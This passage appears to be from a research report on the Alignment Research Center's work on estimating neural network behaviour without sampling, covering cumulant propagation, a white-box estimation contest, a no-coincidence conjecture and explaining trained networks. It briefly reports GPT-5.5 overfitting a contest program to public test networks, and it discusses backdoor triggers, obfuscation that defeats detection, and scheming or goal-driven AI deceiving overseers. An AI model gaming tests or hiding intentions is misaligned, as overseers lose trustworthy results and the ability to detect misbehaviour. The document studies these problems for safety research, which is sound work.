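They also added *trace tracking*. If $K$ is odd, the algorithm tracks one extra number, a sum of the cumulants of order $K+1$ in which neurons appear in pairs. When $K = 1$, this is the layer's total variance. Each neuron in the next layer adds up contributions from the whole layer, so its variance depends on this total. The 2022 version tracked only the means. When Wu and colleagues removed power cumulants and trace tracking from their algorithm, its error no longer fell as the networks got wider, and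 it could no longer compete with sampling.

Their third change makes the algorithm about $n$ times faster without changing its answer. A full table of third-order cumulants has $n^3$ entries, but for a random network it has a *factorized* form that takes only about $n^2$ numbers. *Everything we tried*, by the contest entrant 504aldo, describes this form as a sum of sources. Each ReLU layer makes the distribution a little less like a bell curve, and the algorithm stores that contribution as a few smaller tables, which it then passes through the later layers. But the number of sources grows with each layer, so the amount of arithmetic grows with the square of the depth, and for deep, narrow networks the factorized version takes more arithmetic than the ordinary one.

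Earlier work had also passed means and covariances through networks. Wu and colleagues trace the idea back to at least 1999, when Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton published formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU unit. Wu and colleagues took the covariance formula from Wright and colleagues, who published it in 2024. They extend the method to cumulants of any order and show that this makes it as accurate as one likes on wide enough random networks.

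### Two theorems about wide networks

One run of the network takes about $n^2$ multiplications per layer. Sampling needs $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs for a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, so it takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues proved two results about their estimator $\mathbb{G}(\theta, \varepsilon)$, whose inputs are the weights θ and a tolerance ε between 0 and 1. Both hold for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial activation functions.

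Their basic algorithm matches sampling. As the width grows, its squared error, averaged over random choices of the weights, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\varepsilon)_i - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)_i]\big)^2\Big] = O(\varepsilon^2) \quad\text{in time}\quad O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

for every output $i$. The tolerance may shrink as the network gets wider, but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$.

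The factorized algorithm achieves the same error in time

$$O\!\left(\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

which is faster than sampling by a factor of $n$. This requires $\varepsilon^2$ to be at most about $1/n^2$, so the speedup applies to estimates that are at least as precise as $n^2$ random runs would give.

A rough calculation shows where the factor comes from. Tracking cumulants up to order $K$ leaves a squared error of about $1/n^K$. With $K = 2$ and a width of 1,000, that is one in a million, and most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which takes about $n^3$, or a billion, multiplications per layer. To reach the same error, sampling would need a million runs with a million multiplications per layer each, or a trillion per layer in total. The basic algorithm loses this advantage at some tolerances, because if the target error is slightly smaller than order $K$ can achieve,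 it has to compute all the cumulants of order $K+1$. Factorizing the cumulants from the third order on restores the advantage.

The first theorem meets the requirement of the matching sampling principle for this family of networks, and it does so without an explanation, since random weights have no structure to describe. But the guarantee holds only on average over random networks, so the method can do worse on individual ones. The theorem also doesn't specify the width at which the method starts to beat sampling. It covers only polynomial activations, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs with more work.

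The most serious restriction is the fixed depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^{K}.$$

The mechanistic method's error grows with the network's depth, whereas the error of random sampling doesn't. The researchers don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as depth grows without limit, or as the required precision keeps increasing at a fixed width.

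### Tests against sampling

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. Wu and colleagues estimated the true averages from about 17 billion random runs of each network, far more than any competing method could use. They measured computation by counting arithmetic operations.

For networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions of cumulant propagation beat random sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage shrank from about 1,000-fold with two hidden layers to between 10- and 100-fold with four. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Quasi-Monte Carlo improved on random sampling by at most about 10-fold.

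The error fell in proportion to $1/n^K$ at large widths, as the theory predicts. The method did poorly on narrow networks, and tracking more cumulants could make it worse. GELU and tanh activations gave similar results to ReLU, which suggests that the restriction to polynomials matters more for the proofs than in practice.

Counting operations makes the method look somewhat better than it is in practice. Hilton notes that it is often slower than sampling, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise its code for the hardware. Wu and colleagues expect better code to fix this, since the slow steps account for only a small share of the arithmetic.

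For ARC's purposes, the results on rare events matter more than the average speedup. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output a small probability. Their algorithm was allowed as much computation as 5,695 random runs. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any probability below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's relative error stayed under 30 per cent for probabilities 100 times smaller, around 1 in 570,000. It beat sampling and three other methods until the probabilities fell to around 1 in 57 million.

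This is a better result than ARC had obtained on small language models, where importance sampling performed best. The event is also much simpler, since it is just one number crossing a threshold in a random network with normally distributed inputs. A good estimate of the tail of that number's distribution is therefore enough. Estimating how often a language model writes something catastrophic would require an account of what the model has learned.

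### Training on the estimates

The algorithm's estimates change smoothly with the weights, so a network can be trained by running gradient descent directly on them. Wu and colleagues call this *mechanistic training*. Ordinary training can't respond to a dangerous event that never appears in its examples. A mechanistic estimate of the loss could still include the event, and training would then make it less likely.

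They tried the idea on *distillation*, which trains one network, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher was a random network of width 16, the student had width 8, and both had four hidden layers. In *mechanistic distillation*, the algorithm used the two networks' weights to estimate the average difference between their outputs, and gradient descent adjusted the student to reduce it. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training that used a similar amount of arithmetic per step.

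Wu and colleagues suggest that the estimates may get worse as the student's weights stop being random. The experiment shows that training on such estimates is possible, but it doesn't show any benefit from doing so, because it didn't include a rare and harmful event. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Fischer and colleagues had already used means and covariances in 2022 to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits.

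### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the problem to outsiders through a contest around the end of May 2026. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that ARC had shown its methods break down as depth grows and was very confident that someone could improve them significantly. The contest allowed both *white-box* methods, which use a system's internal workings, and *black-box* methods, which only observe its outputs. However, ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

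Entrants wrote a program that received a random network's weights and returned the average output of each neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the contest page of the company that hosted it, explains that a special software library counted the arithmetic, so that faster hardware would not be an advantage. In the main rounds, the score was

$$\text{mean squared error} \;\times\; \max\!\left(0.1,\ \frac{\text{computation used}}{\text{budget}}\right),$$

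and lower was better. A warm-up round used networks of width 256 with 8 layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the first prize round kept that width but had 32 layers, and offered $50,000. The second round offered another $100,000. Most of the money was for the best scores, but each round also had a prize for algorithmic ideas.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods of the first round, at 32 layers, tended to be variations on sampling. These methods didn't draw their inputs at random. skye_nygaard's entry, described in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), ran every network on the same fixed set of points, spread so evenly over a sphere that any polynomial of degree up to 5 has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere.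 Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, used similar points and corrected the error in the sampled values with a calculation from the weights, which covered only the early layers, where it is still accurate. jamesrahenry's *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026) reports that the correction cut the final error by 17.6 per cent.

Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, made the most thorough attempt to win without sampling. Tracking every third-order cumulant through 32 layers would have required between 1.4 and 3.4 times the entire compute budget, so Pepper kept only a slice of them and trained a model on 499,000 random networks to supply corrections. The estimates still had about four times the error of quasi-Monte Carlo for the same amount of compute. Pepper's answer to the contest's question of whether one can beat running the network many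 times was "no, not yet". Another entrant's *Phase 1 write-up* describes a sampling-free method that did better than Pepper's but also lost to plain sampling.

| First-round entry | Method | Public score (× 10⁻⁸) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader of the public table | Not published | 1.8 |
| Team Puffi | Evenly spread inputs, corrected from the weights | 9.1 |
| skye_nygaard | Evenly spread inputs | 15.5 |
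| Plain random sampling | Random inputs | about 65 |
| *Phase 1 write-up* | Sampling-free | 99.7 |
| Team Puffi's separate entry | Sampling-free | 165 |
| Pepper | Sampling-free, with learned corrections | 195 |

Pepper also measured how much better a sampling-free method could get. When the program received the true means and covariances at every layer, it beat quasi-Monte Carlo by a factor of 4.7 with the same compute. Without them, the small errors that each layer adds ruin the calculation. So the weights allow a better estimate at this depth if someone can find a way to keep those statistics accurate without much compute.

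The published entries are not a fair sample of the field. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, one entrant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 scored better than the entrant's own, nearly all without a write-up. jamesrahenry adds that a final rescoring removed the top two entries, whose errors were lower than any published technique could explain.

For the second round, the organisers switched to networks of width 1,024 with 16 layers to make cumulant propagation more competitive. 504aldo, who had been in about tenth place in September, used the factorized algorithm of Wu and colleagues with $K = 3$ and scored about 200 times better than plain sampling. The algorithm as published would have needed 3.7 times the budget. 504aldo reduced this to a quarter of the budget, partly by storing the contributions of older layers in compressed form and partly by using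 a well-known shortcut for multiplying matrices.

504aldo also found that one number per layer was enough to estimate most of the useful fourth-order information from the covariances. This roughly halved the squared error with almost no extra computation. 504aldo fitted the numbers to eight public networks and could not explain why the relation holds. The relation is useful, but so far it is closer to an observed regularity than to an estimate deduced from the weights.

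The two rounds fit the conjecture that errors depend on the ratio of depth to width. The ratio was 1/8 in the first round and 1/64 in the second, and it was also 1/64 in the experiments with four layers of width 256. jamesrahenry's measurements also fit the conjecture. A simple analytical method and random sampling tied at a depth below 24 layers when the width was 64, and at a depth of at least 48 when the width was 1,024. At the size of the first round's networks, the two methods were almost exactly tied, so sampling with better-chosen inputs could beat the analytical method.

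The contest therefore supports ARC's claim about wide networks and confirms the weakness ARC had admitted on deep ones. It has not yet shown that the best method is mechanistic. In September, the leaders of the second round were more accurate than 504aldo with less compute, and 504aldo didn't know how they did it. The public scores don't decide the prizes, because AIcrowd reruns each team's chosen entry on networks nobody has seen. The second round closed on 17 October, and one entrant said the winners would be announced on 15 November.

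### The part AI systems played

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) encouraged entrants to use language models as much as they liked, which it also regarded as an experiment. AI systems with a clear score to improve might make progress on ARC's core problems by trial and error, but ARC staff weren't sure whether people would learn anything general from the resulting programs.

Many entrants took up the offer. 504aldo reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote every line of the program and its test scripts, while 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments and decided what to submit. Pepper listed Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. After the round closed, Claude found that the most elaborate part of Pepper's program had no measurable effect on accuracy but used 61 per cent of the computation. Removing it would have improved the score by a factor of 1.3.

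AI systems also caused problems. jamesrahenry describes how GPT-5.5 fitted an entrant's program to the public test networks until a second language model caught it. Another entrant suspected that many teams arrived at similar designs because they were using similar AI models. A person directed the work in each documented case, so these entries don't show what an AI system would have achieved alone.

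ARC's staff and visitors spent about a person-year on the stronger conjecture before an OpenAI model disproved it. Hilton and colleagues now call this a strategic mistake, because it was predictable that AI systems would have a good chance of settling such a well-defined question soon. They have since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, so that they can use more capable systems when those arrive.

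## Whether surprising behaviour has an explanation that can be found

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their weights contain nothing to explain. But training produces weights that would almost never occur by chance, so an estimator that treats them as random will usually be wrong about what the network does. The matching sampling principle implies that a short explanation π can correct the estimate. ARC needs such an explanation to exist for every network, and a way to find it with a reasonable amount of computation.

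### Coincidences without a reason

In 2022 Christiano, Neyman and Xu expressed the belief that explanations exist as a condition on heuristic estimators. They called an estimator *sound* if no set of arguments can permanently convince it that a true statement φ has probability zero. Some arguments may push the estimate down, but further arguments must be able to bring it back up:

$$\inf_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}\;\sup_{\pi_{n+1},\dots,\pi_m}\;\tilde{\mathbb{P}}(\varphi,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m)\;>\;0 \quad\text{for every true } \varphi.$$

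The informal idea behind soundness is that everything happens for a reason. If there were only finitely many twin primes, for example, there would have to be an overlooked argument that $x$ and $x+2$ tend not to be prime together. An estimator can easily be sound, for instance by always following the longest argument, so soundness is interesting only in an estimator that is good in other ways.

The idea implies that people who find an unexplained regularity in mathematics will eventually find a heuristic argument for it. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4 slightly more often than remainder 1. Up to 100, the count is 13 to 11. Mathematicians took decades to recognise the explanation, which is that primes and their powers together should split evenly between the two remainders. The square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1, so the primes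 themselves have to leave remainder 3 more often. When ARC discussed the example in 2025, the only proof it cited assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

The 2022 team thought that most well-studied regularities already had an explanation of this kind. Their best candidate for an exception was the consistency of strong systems of axioms. Matolcsi was more worried by the Hadamard conjecture. According to the conjecture, for every multiple of 4 there is a square table with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC looked for a simple heuristic argument and found none. ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the reason it is true.

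For statements about finite objects, such as a particular neural network, requiring only that an explanation be sound is too weak. If a circuit outputs 1 on every input, one can always prove it by trying all $2^n$ inputs, but this doesn't explain why every check succeeded. A useful principle also has to limit the length of the explanation.

### A precise conjecture about reversible circuits

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that an "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics always has a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, he would expect someone to be able to say why, even without a proof. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turns this into a conjecture about circuits. The paper's Alignment Forum version adds that ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and that ARC's confidence in its overall plan depends partly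 on the conjecture.

The conjecture concerns *reversible* circuits, whose gates never send two different inputs to the same output. Such a circuit $C$ shuffles the $2^{3n}$ strings of $3n$ bits. The coincidence, written $P(C)$, is that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros.

If $C$ behaves like a random shuffle, this is extraordinarily unlikely. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and each has a chance of $2^{-n}$ of producing an output that does too. Treating them as independent, the probability that none of them does is

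$$\left(1-2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}} \;\approx\; e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 20$, that probability is about 1 in $2^{1{,}500{,}000}$. ARC suggests random circuits with $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, and for $n = 20$ there are fewer than $2^{250{,}000}$ such circuits, so one wouldn't expect any of them to have the property by luck. Some do have it, such as the circuit that flips every bit and so turns final zeros into final ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure that can be described in a short string of advice.

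More exactly, ARC conjectures that there is an efficient program $V(C,\pi)$ such that whenever $P(C)$ is true, some $\pi$ of length at most polynomial in the size of $C$ makes $V$ accept, and for 99 per cent of random circuits, no $\pi$ makes $V$ accept.

$V$ is allowed to be wrong about some circuits. For example, a circuit might leave the first $n$ bits alone and scramble the other $2n$ without any pattern. Only $2^n$ scrambled strings matter, each with a $2^{-n}$ chance of violating the property, so the circuit has the property with probability about $1/e$, or 37 per cent. Nothing else distinguishes the circuits that have the property from those that don't. Since $V$ must accept the circuits that have it, it will also accept the ones that don't.

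Without this tolerance, the conjecture would imply NP = coNP, which ARC, like most complexity theorists, thinks is false. For any logical formula, one can build a reversible circuit that flips its last $n$ bits unless its first $n$ bits satisfy the formula. This circuit has the property exactly when the formula has no solution. If $V$ accepted only circuits with the property, it could therefore check short certificates that formulas have no solutions. Under the 99 per cent requirement, $V$ only has to detect that a circuit is unusual in a relevant way.

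ARC's earlier attempts show how easily such a conjecture becomes trivial. The first concerned circuits that output 1 on every input, but $V$ could test that without advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC describes another attempt that turned out to be true for an uninteresting reason. If each pair of points from different groups is joined with probability 1/100, three groups of 10,000 points form a network with about a million triangles, give or take a couple of thousand. A network with well over ten million would be an extraordinary coincidence. A fast verifier with short advice can recognise such networks, and outside researchers extended the result to larger polygons and to permanents. ARC concluded that such problems weren't rich enough.

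The evidence for the circuit version is thin. ARC has generated small reversible circuits with the property, and their structure is obvious, but nobody knows whether this holds for larger ones. One commenter argued that most mathematical truths are arbitrary, like the fact that some simple program happens to stop after exactly 100 steps. Hilton replied that the principle doesn't cover such facts, because it requires a reason only for coincidences too improbable to expect by luck given the number of candidates. If it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility that should occur 1 per cent of the time, there are 1,024 such possibilities, and about ten of them will occur by luck.

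*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post by an outside reader, shows that under one extra assumption the 99 per cent can be raised as close to 100 as one likes, although the verifier may become exponentially slower. Its author leans towards thinking the conjecture false, but a refutation would prove NP ≠ coNP, and therefore P ≠ NP. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms, because a proof would have to rule out pure luck for every circuit. No proof or refutation seems to have appeared. The conjecture makes ARC's belief precise, but it is unlikely to provide a quick way to test that belief.

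### Why ARC doesn't ask for proofs

A proof that a network behaves well would be a better explanation than a heuristic argument, if anyone could find one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to find such proofs for very small transformers, the type of network that language models use. ARC funded the work. The team trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, then studied how they did it. A transformer gives different amounts of attention to the numbers in its input. These transformers gave any number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copied what they attended to.

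The team wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies that guarantee a minimum accuracy. Some used a lot of this understanding and others none.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million possible inputs | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into separate paths and check each | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of attention and copying | 2 million | 70.2% |
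| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It works because the model's answer on a sequence of four numbers must be right if its answers on certain simpler sequences are right. This is good evidence that understanding a network shortens proofs about it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations that researchers found by other methods.

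But the shorter proofs guarantee much less, even though the networks are as accurate as before. The last two rows show one reason. Sometimes two terms in a sum depend on the same number. The cruder proof uses the worst value for each term separately, as if that number could take two values at once, and this halves the guarantee.

A deeper problem comes from parts of the network that serve no particular function. The table of attention scores between pairs of numbers has one dominant pattern, about 600 times stronger than the next. The rest looks like noise and has little effect. But the table is a product of several matrices, and a short proof has to bound the noise in each one without multiplying them out. Gross and colleagues therefore had to allow for these small errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made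 the guarantee worthless.

The same thing happens with the earlier sum of 10,000 terms that are each +1 or −1. A heuristic argument can assume the typical size of about 100 until someone points out a pattern in the signs. A proof must allow for a size of 10,000 unless it rules out such a pattern, and proving that no pattern exists is often infeasible, as with the digits of π. In a deep network, the worst case for each layer carries over to the next. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable. ARC's heuristic account of the same small transformers estimates the errors instead of bounding them, and comes much closer to the true accuracy.

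The cost of giving up proof is that someone has to search for structure thoroughly enough to trust the default.

### Counting surprise in bits

Without proof, ARC needs another way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. ARC proposed *surprise accounting*, which adds up two quantities:

$$\text{total surprise} \;=\; \text{surprise of the explanation} \;+\; \text{surprise that remains once one has it}.$$

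An event of probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a correct guess about a fair coin flip carries one bit.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight input bits that always outputs 1. Its two halves take the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. Each half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates with NOT gates scattered among them. Without an explanation, the output for each of the 256 possible inputs counts as a separate coin flip that happened to come up 1, for a total of 256 bits.

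The final gate is an OR, which takes one bit to specify because it could have been an AND. An OR of two random bits is 1 three-quarters of the time, so each input to the circuit now contributes only $\log_2(4/3)$ bits of surprise. At each of 15 matching places in the two halves, the arrangement of NOT gates is either always opposite (next to the inputs) or always the same (further along), which takes 15 more bits to specify. This pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree and raises the chance of a 1 to about 78 per cent. Finally, one half has an AND wherever the other has an OR, which takes another seven bits to specify. The lower half is then exactly the negation of the upper half, so one of the two is always 1.

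| What the explanation includes | Bits to state it | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The final gate and the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All the gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

ARC built the circuit by choosing the upper half at random and then copying and negating it. That process fixed 23 choices, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation. In general, the total for a good explanation should match the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. By the same measure, a lookup table is a good enough explanation if a network has memorised a list of facts and nothing shorter accounts for its answers.

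ARC hoped to write a general-purpose explanation with adjustable parameters and let gradient descent lower its total surprise. The example suggests that a search that moves only towards clear gains could miss an essential step, because noticing the NOT gates improved the total by less than a tenth of a bit on its own. A person who knew exactly how the circuit came about also decided what counted as one bit of explanation in the example. ARC has not published a rule for counting those bits on a real network.

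### Structure that nobody can see in the finished weights

Even if every network has a short explanation, that explanation may be impossible to find by looking at the network. Most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. This is a way to scramble a program without changing what it does, so that if two programs have the same size and always produce the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell which one a scrambled copy came from. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues have explored building this kind of obfuscation from small random changes to reversible circuits, the kind of circuit in ARC's conjecture, though their construction depends on new assumptions about how random such circuits look.

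Obfuscation doesn't contradict the no-coincidence principle, because whoever scrambled a circuit could explain its behaviour by providing the original and a record of the scrambling. But nobody else could work out that explanation from the scrambled circuit. Winer says that analysing a network's weights would be hopeless if someone had scrambled them in this way.

ARC has a theorem on a closely related problem. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied *backdoors*, which are hidden changes that make a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. They defined a game between an attacker and a defender:

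1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function $f$ from some class, such as all circuits up to a certain size.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function $f^*$ from the same class that gives a different answer from $f$ at $x^*$ but differs on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

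The trigger must be random. An attacker who could choose it, or who knew it before choosing $f$, could start with a function that already had a backdoor and remove the backdoor, and the defender could not tell the two cases apart.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost always if ε is small compared with 1/VC. Here VC is the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every possible combination of answers. The best achievable chance of winning is

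$$\max\!\Big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(\text{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\Big),$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. With a dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the defender loses roughly one game in a thousand. The winning strategy is to learn the function from random examples, which will rarely include any that the attacker changed, and predict its answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this several times and raises the alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer.

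When computing power is limited, an efficient defender can still win if an efficient program can learn the class from examples. Some classes can also be defended efficiently even though they can't be learned efficiently. For *decision trees*, which reach an answer through a series of questions about single input bits, the defence takes only as long as running one tree if all inputs are equally likely. But if indistinguishability obfuscation and another standard cryptographic tool exist, no efficient defender can protect circuits in general.

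The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the trigger to the opportunity that a deceptive model waits for, and cautions that the results apply only as far as the analogy holds. The attacker in the proof deliberately uses cryptography, and the theorem gives no reason to think that gradient descent would hide a model's intentions equally well. But the theorem does show that no efficient method that sees only the finished circuit and one input can work in every case, and ARC wants a method that doesn't depend on favourable assumptions about training.

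### Building the explanation during training

The defender in that game never sees how the attacker built the function. ARC proposes to watch a network's training instead and record structure as it forms. Neyman states this as the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle. Let $T$ be a training program that turns a random seed $s$ into weights $\theta_s$. The seed contains every random choice in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The principle says that for every $T$ there is an explaining program $E$ that turns the same seed into an explanation $\pi_s$ and takes at most a constant factor longer than $T$. For a context $c$, let $\mu_s(c)$ and $\sigma_s^2(c)$ be the mean and variance of the trained network's output over random inputs. Averaged over random seeds and contexts, the estimates must satisfy

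$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta_s,\pi_s,c,\varepsilon)-\mu_s(c)\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_s^2(c)\big].$$

As before, the estimator has to be mechanistic and no slower than sampling. The new elements are the limit on $E$ and the average over seeds. Because of the averaging, an unlucky training run may have a poor explanation. If $E$ took exactly as long as $T$, training a model would cost developers twice as much, which Neyman considers a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

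Whenever the model learned something, the explanation would record it, including facts about chemistry or rules of thumb about Go that no human knows. Winer expects this to give the estimator as much knowledge as the model, so it wouldn't miss a plan that relied on such a fact. Winer says it is very loosely correct to describe this as training a second model that is honest by construction.

Matolcsi raised a practical problem with the approach. If a company builds its new models on top of an old one, nobody was recording while the old one learned most of what it knows. Matolcsi's understanding was that this could make the plan unworkable, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

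### What an explanation may take for granted

Matolcsi's larger objection was that some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. The early language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because it absorbed the fact from its training text, and the reasons for that fact lie in American politics. An explanation has to take such *empirical regularities* as given. But if it may also take "the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to" as a given regularity of the data, it is useless against deception. Matolcsi knew of no way to decide which regularities an explanation may take as given.

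ARC's answer at the time was to draw no line and let an automatic search use a limited budget to explain whatever was most worth explaining. Matolcsi thought this would fail too. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An explanation that derived both from gravity would be better by most standards, so the search might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's physics and miss the model's plans. Limiting the search to what the model itself knows would require defining "knows", a problem that is also unsolved in rare-failure estimation.

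Explanations that appeal to goals can also mislead. People reasonably expect food in a shop because the staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. By the same reasoning, a competent AI whose goal is to have the vault's cameras show a diamond will make them show one, whether or not the diamond is there.

One commenter replied that gradient descent already solves this problem. A language model learns to memorise Obama's name but to derive the fact that pears fall from something more general, without being told to, because this lowers the loss. A suitable loss for explanations might work the same way. Matolcsi answered that a network can succeed just by preferring simple patterns that fit the data, and that this preference doesn't get rid of scheming. The search for explanations would have to uncover scheming even when doing so made nothing simpler or more accurate, yet ignore countless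 irrelevant details.

Hilton at first hoped to postpone the question. After discussing it with colleagues, Hilton conceded that it would arise in any realistic application, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. Hilton still expected the question to become easier once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

When Christiano returned to ARC in 2026, he set out a bolder aim. ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational setting, such as a network that plays chess against a known program, and to accept no brute facts. An estimator should be able to deduce how much losing a queen lowers the network's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out games. The search for explanations also no longer requires choosing what deserves explaining. A network with a trillion parameters should have one explanation, about as large as the network, that helps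 answer typical questions about it. The estimator handles the remaining unstructured detail by computing for longer.

For facts about the outside world, Christiano would prefer the simplest ones that suffice. "Obama follows Barack" takes very little to state, but "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model, so no sensible learner would adopt it as a fact about the data. This is a reasonable answer to the example, but it assumes that a search can find simpler facts that imply the good behaviour, which ARC hasn't tested. Christiano accepts that the new position makes the early steps of the plan harder. The advantage of the new position is that ARC can no longer excuse a failure on a purely computational task by calling the behaviour an empirical regularity. Matolcsi, who had put the chance of the ambitious plan working at about zero, was no longer close enough to the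 work to judge the update.

It also remains unclear what an explanation of this kind would look like. Winer's best guess is some form of compression. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Random strings have the highest Kolmogorov complexity, even though they have no pattern to describe. *Sophistication* measures only the pattern. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. An explanation of that sort would describe a trained network as a typical draw from some unusual distribution, and ARC's methods for random networks might then apply.

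The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all the weights of AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself, so a very short program describes it completely. But running that program means repeating the whole of training, which is too slow for an estimator with limited time. Winer suggests supplying a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before, but calls these thoughts half-baked because ARC does not yet have a single non-trivial example that it fully understands. Winer thinks good toy examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

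## Whether the methods extend to trained networks

ARC wants estimates for trained networks, but cumulant propagation tracks relations among only a few neurons at a time. In a wide random network, the relations it leaves out are tiny. Hilton explains that training can make some of them large, and then it is no longer safe to drop them.

Suppose, as an extreme example, that ten neurons each output +1 or −1 independently with equal probability, and an eleventh outputs the product of the other ten. Any ten of the eleven are independent, so every joint cumulant of two to ten different neurons is zero. An algorithm that tracks cumulants up to the fourth order would therefore estimate the average product of all eleven outputs at 0, when the product is always 1. Tracking cumulants up to the eleventh order is infeasible because a layer of 256 neurons has about $3 \times 10^{26}$ eleventh-order cumulants.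 Random weights would almost never produce such a relation, but gradient descent might if the relation lowered the loss. The explanation would then need to specify which eleven neurons are related.

Hilton compares the task to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The inductive step would be a rule that updates the explanation each time gradient descent changes the weights, so that the explanation always lists the relations that currently matter. Hilton expects this step to be much harder than the base case, and ARC was still looking for such a rule in May 2026.

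Hilton doubts that describing the trained weights as a typical draw from some unusual distribution would work as stated. A network could first scramble its weights with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and then use only the scrambled numbers. The explanation would then have to describe those numbers instead of the weights.

### Training only the last layer

ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network kept most of the network random. Neyman describes it in the Alignment Research Center's account of its work in 2025. The network has $n_0$ inputs, one very wide hidden layer of $n_1$ neurons, and a single output:

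$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n_1} v_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x), \qquad \text{output} = \psi\big(f(x)\big).$$

The first-layer weights $w_j$ are random, the inputs are normally distributed, and φ and ψ are fixed functions. Only the second-layer weights $v_j$ come from training. The estimator has to match sampling for every choice of $v_j$, on average over the random first layer. In a harder version, a second algorithm must also produce the explanation from the record of training, in time proportional to the record's length.

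Cumulant propagation isn't reliable here because someone can choose the $v_j$ so that the simple parts of the hidden neurons' outputs cancel and complicated parts remain. The largest cumulants may then be high-order.

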